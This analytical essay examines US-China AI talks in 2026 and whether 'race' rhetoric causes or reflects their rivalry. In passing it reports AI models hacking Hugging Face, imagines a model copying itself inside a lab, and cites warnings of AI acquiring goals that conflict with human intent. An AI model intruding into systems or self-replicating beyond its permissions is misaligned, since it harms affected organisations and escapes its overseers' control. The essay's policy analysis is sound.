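Official talks on AI had been frozen for two years when Donald Trump flew to Beijing in May 2026. By early December he and Xi Jinping had met three times that year, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen, and a fourth meeting is due at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the two countries' leaders had never met so many times in one year, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). American officials kept speaking of a race throughout.

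### Beijing in May

Trump arrived while his government was taking hostile steps against China. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) lists sanctions on three Chinese companies whose satellite images had helped Iran strike American forces, and a memo in which the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Chinese organizations of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI. Two days before Trump landed, prosecutors unsealed charges that the mayor of a California city had acted as an illegal Chinese agent.

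The United States and China still agreed to start a new round of AI safety talks. On 14 May Bessent said in Beijing that they would establish a safety protocol. CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026) reports that he said the dialogue was possible because the United States was "in the lead".

Specialists disagreed about what the summit had achieved. A commentary from Fudan University said the summit had brought AI into a more pragmatic framework for talks between the two countries. The American and other scholars consulted for *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, from Stanford University's DigiChina project, were less sure that the new channels would achieve much. Zongyuan Zoe Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. agreed to strategic stability in Beijing*, called the result "a mutually useful ambiguity", since Washington could advertise deals at home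 while Beijing advertised a doctrine of stable relations.

It took four months for the agreement to lead to a meeting. Reuters reported on 21 July that the governments were planning an official AI dialogue, according to Asia Times (2026). Chinese commentators said that Washington wanted the talks because it feared losing its advantage, particularly after China had formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai on 17 July. Bessent, by contrast, had told Americans that talks were safe because their country was ahead. Each explanation made the talks easier to defend to a domestic audience. The Chinese explanation fits the dates poorly, because Trump and Xi had agreed to talk two months before the Shanghai conference.

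### New York and Washington in September

On 9 September, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026) reported Bessent's warning that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race. Eleven days later, Bessent spent about eight hours with the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, at JPMorgan Chase's New York headquarters. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, and the Chinese trade negotiator Li Chenggang also took part, according to *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (eNCA, 2026). Bessent and He also talked alone.

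Bessent told reporters afterward that the United States had proposed a way for each country to notify the other of an AI incident "that rises up to a national security level". The Chinese delegation did not speak to the press, and Stanciuc noted that a day later Beijing had still not said whether it accepted the proposal.

Trump then argued against rules for AI that week, attacking a "globalist scheme" at the UN on 22 September and, hours before he met Xi, posting about leaving the technology exactly where it was. Bessent's proposal for an alert line contradicted neither statement. An alert line creates no international regulator and restricts no company, so a president who opposes regulation can accept one.

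When the summit ended, Greer said it had produced "no specific new AI developments", according to *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026). Late that night, the administration announced two, the SI Dialogue and the incident channel, in a White House fact sheet titled *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Greer may have spoken before officials had finished the wording, or he may have thought the channel was old news because Bessent had already proposed it in public. Either way, the administration did not treat the AI agreement as the summit's main achievement.

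The governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, and Trump and Xi extended their trade truce by two months, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). On 28 September Beijing called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, as The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026) reported. About a week after the summit, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, but he did not abandon the dialogue or the channel.

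### Chips, then Shenzhen

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the plan in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York on 10 November. He said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. He also said Americans should have "no illusions" about their differences with China.

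On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips. The new measures also covered chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese customers can rent computing power without importing hardware. Three days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour. They hugged, and Xi said that Trump's efforts would "go down in history", according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Xinhua's English account of the meeting did not mention chips, whereas in Geneva in 2024 Chinese officials soon turned the conversation to export controls.

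Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what the minimum should be. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), which relays the interview, also reports that he said the same day that he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it. On 20 November Bessent announced the understanding on military AI, which Xinhua had not reported.

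Trump and Xi also met Russian President Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen, and the three announced agreements on energy and nuclear risks, according to Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026). The meeting may matter for later AI agreements. Beijing took so long to accept human control of nuclear weapons in 2024 partly because Moscow opposed similar language, and three-way talks on nuclear risks could make that less of an obstacle.

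### Has the SI Dialogue met?

The Korea Times quoted a White House promise in September that "the next exchange will occur by November 2026". The word "next" implies American officials counted the New York meeting as the first exchange, although Trump had not yet renamed the technology and Bessent was still calling the talks the "US-China AI dialogue". China's commerce ministry also counted New York as a first dialogue.

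It is unclear whether another session has taken place. Bessent said beforehand that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue. Afterward neither he nor Xinhua described a separate session, named any delegates or said the two sides had exchanged test methods. Neither government appears to have announced a session since. They may regard the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange, officials may have met without publicity, or the session may be late.

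The only publicly known participants are the economic officials who met in New York, and they are poorly placed to discuss how advanced models fail. The governments could still send technical staff to a later session, though the Geneva talks included officials from science and industry ministries and produced no agreement.

### How deep the outcomes go

| Outcome | Depth | Who has announced it | State in early December 2026 |
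|---|---|---|---|
| New round of AI talks (May) | Talks | Both governments | Led to the New York meeting |
| SI Dialogue (September) | Talks | Both governments | No separate session announced since New York |
| "Minimum guardrails" (November) | Stated principles at most | Trump | The leaders did not define the minimum |
| Humans involved in military AI decisions (November) | Stated principles | Bessent | No published text |
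| Incident channel (September) | Incident alerts | Both governments | Agreed, with no sign that it is working yet |
| Exchange of test methods (November) | Exchange of test methods | Bessent, as something he expected | No exchange announced |
| Verified limits | Verified limits | Nobody | Neither government has proposed any |

Only the talks have clearly taken place. The deeper commitments are promises about what officials will do later, and the only public evidence for several of them is an American official's description.

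Bessent's descriptions of the understanding on military AI differed in what they would allow. He first told CNBC that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes. He then said it should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne. Many warships carry guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, because a sailor would react too slowly. A rule about any military decision would forbid this, while a rule about major operations would allow it and would probably also let a drone choose its own targets once a commander had ordered the attack.

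The narrower version is more plausible, since neither government would be likely to give up existing defences in an hour's conversation. It is also easier to keep because, like the Lima statement on nuclear weapons, it requires very little of either side.

### What an alert would involve

Both governments have announced the incident channel, but they have not said publicly how it will work. At least three matters are unsettled:

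- **Which incidents count.** Bessent's threshold is a matter of national security, which leaves much to judgement. An American company's model might break into a Chinese bank during a test. Criminals might use a Chinese open model to attack American hospitals, without its developer knowing. A model might copy itself inside a laboratory and harm nobody abroad. It is not obvious that all of these would qualify, or that either government would report an AI agent that its own spies had sent.
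- **Who staffs the channel.** The Treasury and a vice-premier negotiated it, but the first people to learn of an incident would probably be company engineers or a cybersecurity agency. Neither government has named an office that must answer at any hour, or said how companies would pass on what they know.
- **What follows an alert.** The receiving government might expect technical details, a promise to shut the model down, or compensation. The sender might want an assurance that its admission will not lead to sanctions.

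Washington and Moscow were more precise in their 1971 agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war. They promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and could create a risk of war. That was an easier subject, because a possible nuclear explosion is much simpler to recognise than a dangerous act by a computer program.

Definitions matter because a government that can choose will often prefer silence. Suppose that the rival would otherwise mistake an accident for an attack with probability m, that the mistake would do harm H, and that an alert would prevent it. Admitting the accident costs the government L, in embarrassment at home and secrets revealed. It will send the alert only if

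m × H > L

If a misread accident would do harm H = 20 and reporting it would bring a political loss L = 3, in invented units, the government reports any accident with more than a 15% chance of being misread. If opponents can accuse the president of confessing weakness to the main competitor, L might rise to 8, and the government would then stay silent unless the chance exceeded 40%. Race language could therefore make the channel less useful without stopping governments from agreeing to it. A clear duty to report would reduce L, because officials could say they had no choice. The calculation leaves out the damage if the rival later discovers a hidden accident, which would make silence less attractive.

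Even a well-designed hotline works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers and Beijing refused. China's leaders evidently thought that talking would look like accepting the shootdown. Beijing could also refuse to respond to an AI alert during a dispute over Taiwan.

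### A deal for people who want to win

The administration presented the talks at home in ways that fitted its language about winning. The most visible example is the new name for AI, which Trump had introduced at the UN General Assembly, according to The News International's *Trump says Superintelligence will be a 'big topic' with Xi* (2026). He said "artificial" made the intelligence sound "fake", and that all US documents would use the "much more accurate" term.

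Washington now uses "super intelligence" for every kind of AI, which could cause confusion in later negotiations. Some researchers want governments to forbid or delay superintelligence in its usual sense of AI far beyond human ability, and such a proposal could sound like one to limit the whole industry. Chinese officials still write "AI", which avoids this problem, but the two governments therefore use different names for the subject of their agreement.

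Putting the Treasury in charge also made the talks look less like arms control. Officials discussed AI alongside tariffs and farm exports, with Chinese counterparts they already met regularly about trade. Security officials and diplomats had led the delegations in Geneva in 2024. A trade channel helps because both sides want something from it, but a tariff dispute could now interrupt work on AI incidents.

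American officials described the talks as compatible with keeping the lead, and sometimes as a result of it. After Shenzhen, Bessent said that competition would not affect the military understanding. In the same interview he said American laboratories had to stay ahead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using. He cited cyberattacks as a reason to win, although the two countries could address them jointly through the incident channel.

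The chip restrictions of 16 November also made the meeting easier to defend. They resemble Cold War bargains in which presidents promised new weapons or more tests to senators who distrusted an agreement, but there is no evidence that Trump's officials planned them to make the meeting easier to defend. Jensen Huang had just resigned from Nvidia over the spy scandal, which was already adding to the pressure for tighter controls. Bessent had also spoken of differences over the restrictions between the Treasury and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, and he played these down after the summit.

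Beijing's reaction to the restrictions was mild, perhaps because it expected them or had begun to rely less on American chips. Bessent said Chinese companies were ordering few of Nvidia's H200s, the best model they could buy with a licence, while they tried to build their own chips. The few orders could also mean they wanted better American chips than Washington would sell.

### Why 2026 and not 2025?

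Trump and Xi agreed to talk in May 2026, so any explanation of why the talks resumed has to fit that date. This rules out some causes that seem important if one starts from the Washington summit.

Democrats wrote to the administration in September, too late to have restarted the talks, and the most prominent company statements also came too late. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that month that "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", according to ABC News. Such statements, and the company speeches at the UN Security Council, may have made the agreement easier to announce. Altman attended the state dinner for Xi, along with executives who opposed a slowdown.

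The summer's incidents also came after the agreement in Beijing, but they may have influenced its content. In the best-known case, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face. According to Roytburg, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told the Security Council that his team tried to defend itself with closed American models, but their safeguards blocked the work, so it used an open Chinese model instead. In May Bessent had spoken of a general safety protocol, and by September he was proposing a specific system for reporting incidents. The break-ins are a likely reason for the change, although he does not appear to have cited them.

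Worry about hacking goes back to the spring. In the weeks around the Beijing summit, the administration was drafting its order on testing advanced models, after Anthropic's Mythos had shown how well such models could hack. Officials alarmed by an American model had reason to wonder what Chinese developers would build next. This explains the White House's interest in the subject in May better than the summer's incidents do.

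The trade truce best explains the timing. During the 2025 tariff war, Beijing restricted rare earth exports. Trump and Xi agreed to a truce in Busan, South Korea, that October. Trump then visited Beijing, Xi later visited Washington, and AI was added to a schedule of meetings held mainly to preserve the truce. Before the Washington summit, Kurt Campbell, a former deputy secretary of state, told the news agency AFP that a truce was one of the only things to hope for in the short term.

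If this explanation is right, the AI talks depend on a relationship that has little to do with AI. Trump and Xi have extended the truce only until 10 January 2027. Trump also has political reasons to keep buying time. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told Ng that farm sales to China could help Trump after his party's midterm losses in agricultural states.

Trump's hawkish record doesn't explain the timing well, because he was at least as hostile to China in 2025, when there were no talks. It may help explain why Republicans accepted the talks, since a president who had fought a trade war could say he was negotiating from strength. But the agreements were so shallow that Republicans would have had little to attack whichever president had made them.

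### The same words, a different result

The events of 2026 weaken the claim that race talk prevents cooperation, and even the looser claim that it makes meetings rarer or later. American officials spoke of winning both in 2025, when the two governments did not discuss AI's risks, and in 2026, when their leaders met more often than ever, so this language cannot explain the change. The language might still have lengthened the freeze, but a trade war and an administration with no interest in AI safety are enough to explain the freeze.

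There is better evidence that race talk makes agreements shallower. Nothing the two governments agreed in 2026 restricts what either can build, and in September Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times. This is closer to direct evidence than most of what is available on AI, because the person who decides stated his motive. But Trump also dislikes regulation that has nothing to do with China, and a leader who wants to stay ahead would refuse limits even if he never said so in public. Nobody has reported that either side turned down a stronger agreement for fear of critics at home.

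The agreements have survived one small test. Washington tightened its chip controls and a spy scandal hit America's most valuable AI supplier, yet the Shenzhen meeting went ahead and Trump asked Xi for more cooperation on AI. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) still thought that the chip curbs, the unfinished tariff deal and political changes in Washington could strain relations.

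Trump has also made the arrangement sound personal, telling Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, instead saw the September agreements as an attempt to make stability depend less on the two leaders by giving work to officials and soldiers. For AI, that would require a staffed channel and regular sessions of the dialogue, and neither government has yet shown that it has them. They could announce both at the Miami summit. A harder test will come if the truce lapses in January, because AI talks run by trade officials could easily stop too.

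## Does the framing cause the trouble, or only reflect a real rivalry?

The 2026 agreements don't limit what the United States or China can build. Years of talk about winning may have led officials and voters to see any limit as a defeat. Or the two governments may have conflicting interests that would rule out limits anyway, and the talk only describes that conflict. More careful language would help if the talk is the cause, but would do almost nothing if the conflicting interests are.

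### How a false story could come true

In 1948, the sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for a false belief that makes people act in ways that make it true. In his example, depositors hear that a sound bank is about to fail, rush to withdraw their money, and so cause it to fail.

In the AI version of this argument, Americans wrongly believe that China is racing to build superintelligence. They speed up their own development, loosen safety rules and cut China off from advanced chips. Chinese leaders conclude that they must not come second, so they start to race. Americans then take the Chinese effort as proof that their original belief was right.

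Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, distinguished the dangers of a race narrative from those of an actual race. The dangers they considered included developers cutting corners on safety and a higher risk of conflict. They also thought the rhetoric reflected real changes, since companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and China had just announced its ambition to lead.

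In his 2025 essay "The Most Dangerous Fiction", which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes at length, Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that the only race to AGI is among companies based mostly in the United States. He accepts that a leading country might one day make its advantage permanent, but he disputes the claim that China is trying to do so now. He also worries that people in government disagree about the stakes, since some expect superintelligence and others see an ordinary technology. He asks whether nuclear deterrence would have worked if leaders had held vastly different ideas of how destructive the weapons were.

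Rendall and colleagues add that neither country has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. Washington has even let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China, which a government determined to reach superintelligence first would be unlikely to allow. They also suggest that either government could interrupt the cycle without a treaty by publishing what it learns about keeping AI under control. This would make its rival's systems safer and signal that it wants to avoid a race.

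Writers in both countries have made similar arguments. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, traced how messaging from AI companies and their investors shifted from optimistic to zero-sum over about two years. She thinks the newer messaging wins government support but gives China a reason to race. A paper from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, calls the race framing "not merely rhetorical" because it changes how officials, companies and the public in both countries understand the relationship.

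The argument has the least evidence for its claim that China responds to American beliefs. Nobody has published a Chinese document in which officials decide to spend more because of an American speech. Beijing has visibly responded to chip controls, but those are actions rather than talk. Foreign Affairs' *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes American controls and Chinese countermeasures escalating until a cornered China looks for leverage, possibly in the Taiwan Strait. Race talk would still be partly responsible for this escalation if it helped bring about the controls, but not if American officials would have imposed them anyway.

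### The case that the rivalry comes first

Some disputes between the two governments have nothing to do with how anyone describes AI. Beijing claims Taiwan, Washington sells the island weapons, and Taiwanese factories make a large share of the world's advanced chips. In 2024 American officials disclosed that hackers linked to the Chinese state had broken into several American telephone companies. That year prosecutors also charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI secrets while working secretly for Chinese companies. Beijing has its own complaints, including over 2014 reports that the US National Security Agency had broken into Huawei's servers. An official deciding whether to share methods for testing dangerous models would have to consider these disputes even if American politicians had never described AI as a race.

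The military uses of AI are also real. In *The Great AI Game*, an Austrian policy analysis, Späth (2026) reports that American planners used an AI targeting system in February 2026 to help select more than 1,000 targets in Iran within 24 hours. Späth considers AI "genuinely first-past-the-post" for the United States and China, because having the best models and the most computing power and talent will help decide which of them dominates.

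Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect more advanced AI to upset the balance of power. They propose a deterrent called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which each country would sabotage a rival's project if the rival seemed close to controlling superintelligence alone. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the reasoning into steps. China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence, so it would act to prevent that, and the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. On this account, the conflict comes from what the technology could do, so friendlier language would not remove it.

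The difficulty of checking an AI limit is probably the best argument on this side. Cold War satellites could photograph missile silos, and inspectors could watch a missile's destruction. A data centre looks the same from above whether it is training a dangerous model or running a shopping service. An inspector would need to know what the chips are computing, which may mean seeing the software that each side most wants to hide from a rival it suspects of spying. Researchers have proposed tamper-resistant chips and records that might confirm the size of a training run without exposing the model, but neither government has adopted them. As this argument would lead us to expect, the two governments agreed in 2026 to talk and exchange alerts, but neither proposed a limit.

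Ferguson (2026), a historian at Stanford's Hoover Institution, wrote in June that two "barely controlled" races were under way, one among companies and one between the superpowers. He saw little sign of an arms control agreement between the superpowers. The SI Dialogue and the incident channel came later, but neither limits arms.

Several analysts accept that the rivalry is real but deny that anyone can win it. Lawfare argues that AI competition has no finish line and that knowledge leaks as rivals quickly copy and distil it. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* points out that America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years, and puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at two to three months, down from an earlier estimate of 12 to 14. Späth himself finds that open models keep catching up with the leaders within months, which is hard to reconcile with a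 single winner. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) adds that the two countries are following different paths to leadership.

The argument from future capability also depends on talk more than it seems to. Nobody has seen superintelligence, so a leader can judge what it would do for its owner only from forecasts, essays and advisers. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction for that reason. A Chinese leader who expects an American superintelligence to disempower China may have got the idea partly from Americans who say it will. The disputes over Taiwan, spying and existing weapons do not depend on talk in this way.

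### What alarm might achieve

Race talk might also help by making leaders pay attention to AI. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," Samm Sacks of New America told Transformer. She meant it as a criticism, but someone seeking money for safety research could use the same tactic. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) similarly calls the race "a convenient fiction that marshals money and minds".

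The Stimson Center's *Beyond the Space Race* notes that the race between the United States and the Soviet Union eventually led to agreements such as the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. The treaty banned nuclear weapons in orbit and barred countries from claiming the Moon. The US Senate approved it unanimously during the Vietnam War, two years before the first Moon landing. The contest for prestige did not prevent a legal agreement, but the two governments gave up little, since neither military had much use for bombs in orbit. So far, alarm about China has led to AI chip controls and military budgets more readily than to safety research.

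Leopold Aschenbrenner made a bolder case in 2024, arguing that a country with a healthy lead can use part of it for safety work when the danger is greatest. Once the United States was plainly going to win, it could offer China a deal. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept safety rules and limits on the technology's spread. In his view, China would agree because it would have no better option.

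Rendall and colleagues doubt several of his assumptions, since China might attack before the United States got that far, and an American government with such a lead might not care about safety. Katzke and Futerman (2024) object more generally, in *The Manhattan Trap*, that the assumptions behind a race also show why it is dangerous. If superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and states put their survival first, then a race makes war more likely, because the state that is falling behind has the most reason to strike.

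Aschenbrenner's deal would also be hard for China to trust, because a country strong enough to dictate the terms could break them afterwards. If Asia Society's estimate of a lead of two to three months is right, a developer that spent half a year on extra safety work would lose its lead before it finished. Bessent gave some support to a weaker version of the idea when he said in 2026 that talks were possible because the United States was ahead. But he was explaining why Washington was willing to talk, so his remark is not evidence that the lead won any concession from Beijing.

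### Is China racing?

The story of a race can be a false prophecy only if China was not already racing. "China" could mean the state or its companies, and "racing" could mean a race toward AGI or toward superintelligence. People who disagree about whether China was racing often cite true facts about different actors and goals.

China's AI Plus plan of 2025 doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says the country will "explore development paths" for general AI, which Transformer reads as a sign that Beijing has not committed to any approach. The Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能), translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", so it can simply mean AI with many uses. In People's Daily, the state planning commission compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. But the five-year plan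 ranks above the AI Plus plan, and including general AI there is at least a small step toward it.

Transformer also reports that Beijing has not centralized the country's computing power, a step the publication considers necessary for a serious state-led attempt at AGI. This is good evidence that China has no Manhattan Project for AGI, but it does little to show that nobody there is racing. The American government has not centralized computing power either, yet American companies are racing each other.

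American companies are spending far more than Chinese ones. Transformer contrasts the roughly $2 billion that Zhipu AI has raised with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone has invested in OpenAI. Alibaba is a fairer comparison because Zhipu is small. In February 2025 Alibaba promised 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) for AI and cloud computing over three years, or nearly $18 billion a year. American companies are putting hundreds of billions into data centres.

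The gap may reflect a shortage of chips and capital rather than a lack of ambition. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI told Transformer that China's strategy of spreading AI through the economy suits its strengths, which include a large industrial base and abundant data. If shortages are holding China back, selling it more chips could start the race that Ó hÉigeartaigh calls a fiction, but the sales would matter much less if Beijing does not want superintelligence. American arguments about export controls often rest on an unstated guess about which explanation is true.

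The evidence has also changed since some of these judgements. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described AGI as a step on the way to superintelligence. By August 2026 China had released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). A Global Times article, *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026), called it the world's largest open-source model. Building a model of that size shows a willingness to spend heavily on scale, though size is a poor measure of ability.

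jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, a blog post from late November, collects more recent signs. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, "a very plain idea". The blogger's impression is that Chinese companies are starting to expect AGI but not superintelligence.

On 16 November, as jacquesthibs also reports, the Communist Party's journal of theory, *Qiushi*, published a warning about an "intelligence explosion", saying that AI might acquire goals that conflict with what people intend and that humanity might not survive the result. According to Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, no Chinese publication of similar authority had used such strong words about this danger. The article presented superintelligence as a shared danger rather than a prize, but it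 did not call for slowing down, and some readers took it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

Officials sometimes combine the shared-risk and race frames. In September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called for a comprehensive system to control AI risks. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reported this alongside a description of AI as a key area of global technological competition.

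Some Chinese companies are pursuing AGI, but the state has not publicly committed itself to superintelligence. The recent change in tone could mean that talk of a race is beginning to create one. It could just as well mean that Chinese engineers watched American models improve and concluded that AGI was worth pursuing, which they would have done without any speeches from Washington.

### Why the two are hard to separate

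Rivalry can make harmless talk of a race look harmful. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a historian sorts 40 years of relations between two countries by whether each year was tense and whether politicians talked loudly of a race.

| | Loud race talk | Little race talk |
|---|---|---|
| Tense years | 16 years, 4 with an agreement | 4 years, 1 with an agreement |
| Calm years | 4 years, 3 with an agreement | 16 years, 12 with an agreement |
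| All years | 20 years, 7 with an agreement (35%) | 20 years, 13 with an agreement (65%) |

The countries reach agreements much less often when politicians talk of a race, but only because such talk is more common in tense years. In tense years they agree a quarter of the time whether the talk is loud or not, and in calm years they agree three-quarters of the time either way.

Comparing only equally tense years, the natural correction, can hide real harm if talk itself makes relations tense, as people who believe in the self-fulfilling prophecy think. Suppose that talk turned 10 of the 16 loud, tense years from calm to tense, and that this cut the chance of an agreement in each from 75% to 25%. The talk would have prevented about five agreements, but the table would be exactly the same.

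An event that changed the amount of race talk without changing the rivalry would help separate their effects. American elections come close, because candidates compete to sound tough on a schedule that Beijing does not control. If presidents regularly refused terms in election years that they accepted in other years, domestic politics would be the likely reason. Ford's postponement of SALT II in 1976 fits this pattern, but the Washington summit of 2026 does not, since Trump announced two AI agreements less than six weeks before the midterms. Elections also take up a president's time, so even a clear pattern would not prove that language was responsible.

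Both explanations can be partly true. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026) introduces a collection of essays, in one of which the historian Lawrence Freedman describes how domestic pressure can lock states into competitions as much as real necessity does. In another, Verity Harding, who directs the project behind the collection, accepts that countries will compete over AI but argues that calling it an arms race leaves fewer chances to collaborate.

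### Climate talks in hostile years

Climate change can be compared with AI safety because it involves the same two governments and threatens both countries. In February 2021 President Biden warned that China would "eat our lunch" if the United States did not invest in its infrastructure. In March senior American and Chinese diplomats traded accusations in front of cameras in Alaska. Yet in April their climate envoys, John Kerry and Xie Zhenhua, issued a joint statement, and in November, at the UN climate conference in Glasgow, the two countries made a surprise declaration on cutting emissions. A month later, with almost no opposition, Congress passed a law against imports made with forced labour in Xinjiang.

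| Date | Climate or AI | Outcome | Likeliest reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | Climate | Joint declaration in Glasgow | Both governments wanted the conference to succeed |
| August 2022 | Climate | Beijing suspended talks | Pelosi's visit to Taiwan |
| November 2023 | Climate | New joint statement before the Woodside summit | Both leaders wanted to repair relations |
| 2025 | Climate and AI | No cooperation on either | The Trump administration had little interest in either |
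| 2026 | AI | SI Dialogue and incident channel | A trade truce and worry about hacking |

American politicians called China a competitor throughout these years, so their language cannot explain why cooperation stopped and started. Beijing suspended cooperation in 2022 after an action, rather than a change in language, and the later break followed a change of president. This is fairly good evidence that hostile language at home does not prevent shallow agreements.

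Climate cooperation is much weaker evidence about deep agreements than about shallow ones. In the climate agreements, each government set its own targets and neither admitted the other's inspectors. Scientists can estimate a country's emissions from fuel statistics and satellites, so governments could hide little. A country that cuts its emissions does not fall behind militarily, and Chinese companies profit from selling solar panels. Agreement on AI limits would be harder than agreement on climate even if politicians talked about both in the same way.

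The climate talks also depended on the rest of the US-China relationship. In September 2021 China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, told Kerry that cooperation on climate could not remain an oasis if a desert surrounded it.

### What negotiators have recorded

Participants sometimes say that politics at home changed what they asked for, as in climate diplomacy. Their accounts are the most direct evidence available.

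In 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that bound rich countries but not developing ones such as China. The Kyoto Protocol was such a treaty, and President Bill Clinton never asked the Senate to approve it. At the 2015 Paris conference, the final draft said that developed countries "shall" set economy-wide targets for cutting emissions. American lawyers thought the word would create a legal duty that needed the Senate's approval. Kerry, then secretary of state, later said he had told the French hosts that the United States could not support the agreement with that wording, and they changed "shall" to "should".

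The Paris case meets a demanding standard of evidence because we know which term was abandoned, that the other governments were ready to accept it, and what reason the person who refused it gave. But the obstacle was broad opposition to climate policy in the Senate, and fear of losing to China was only part of that opposition.

Norman Cousins, who carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev, recalled Kennedy saying that both leaders faced similar pressure from hard-liners who treated any step toward peace as appeasement. This account supports the idea that talk of surrender constrains leaders, although a president has reason to tell an intermediary that domestic pressure limits what he can do.

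Nothing comparable exists for AI, even in Jake Sullivan's accounts of the Geneva talks. Quotations from officials can also change as writers repeat them. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* attributes to Sullivan a passage about keeping China from "beating us to the AI punch", but Axios reporters wrote it to summarize private conversations with several Biden officials.

### What would settle the question

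Some of the necessary documents exist but are secret:

- **Negotiating instructions and drafts from Geneva in 2024 and New York in 2026.** A draft that offered inspections or a ceiling, with a note that Congress would never accept it, would support the view that domestic politics is the obstacle. A note that the offer would expose American secrets or give up the lead would support the view that interests are. The State Department usually publishes such records decades later.
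- **Chinese budget and planning papers.** When officials asked for more money for AI, they may have cited American speeches, chip controls, or the performance of American models. Only the speeches would be direct evidence for the self-fulfilling prophecy. Beijing may never release these papers.

Researchers could collect other evidence now by counting race language month by month since 2017 in Congress, company submissions and the newspapers of both countries, and comparing the counts with the dates of decisions on chips, budgets and talks. Race language would look like a cause if it regularly surged before new restrictions with no Chinese action in between, and more like a reflection of a real rivalry if it surged after Chinese advances such as DeepSeek's model of January 2025.

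Researchers could also interview serving officials and congressional staff, with a promise of anonymity, and ask which terms they had ruled out and why. Few would admit to rejecting a sensible safety measure for fear of looking weak, but several independent accounts of the same abandoned proposal would be hard to dismiss.
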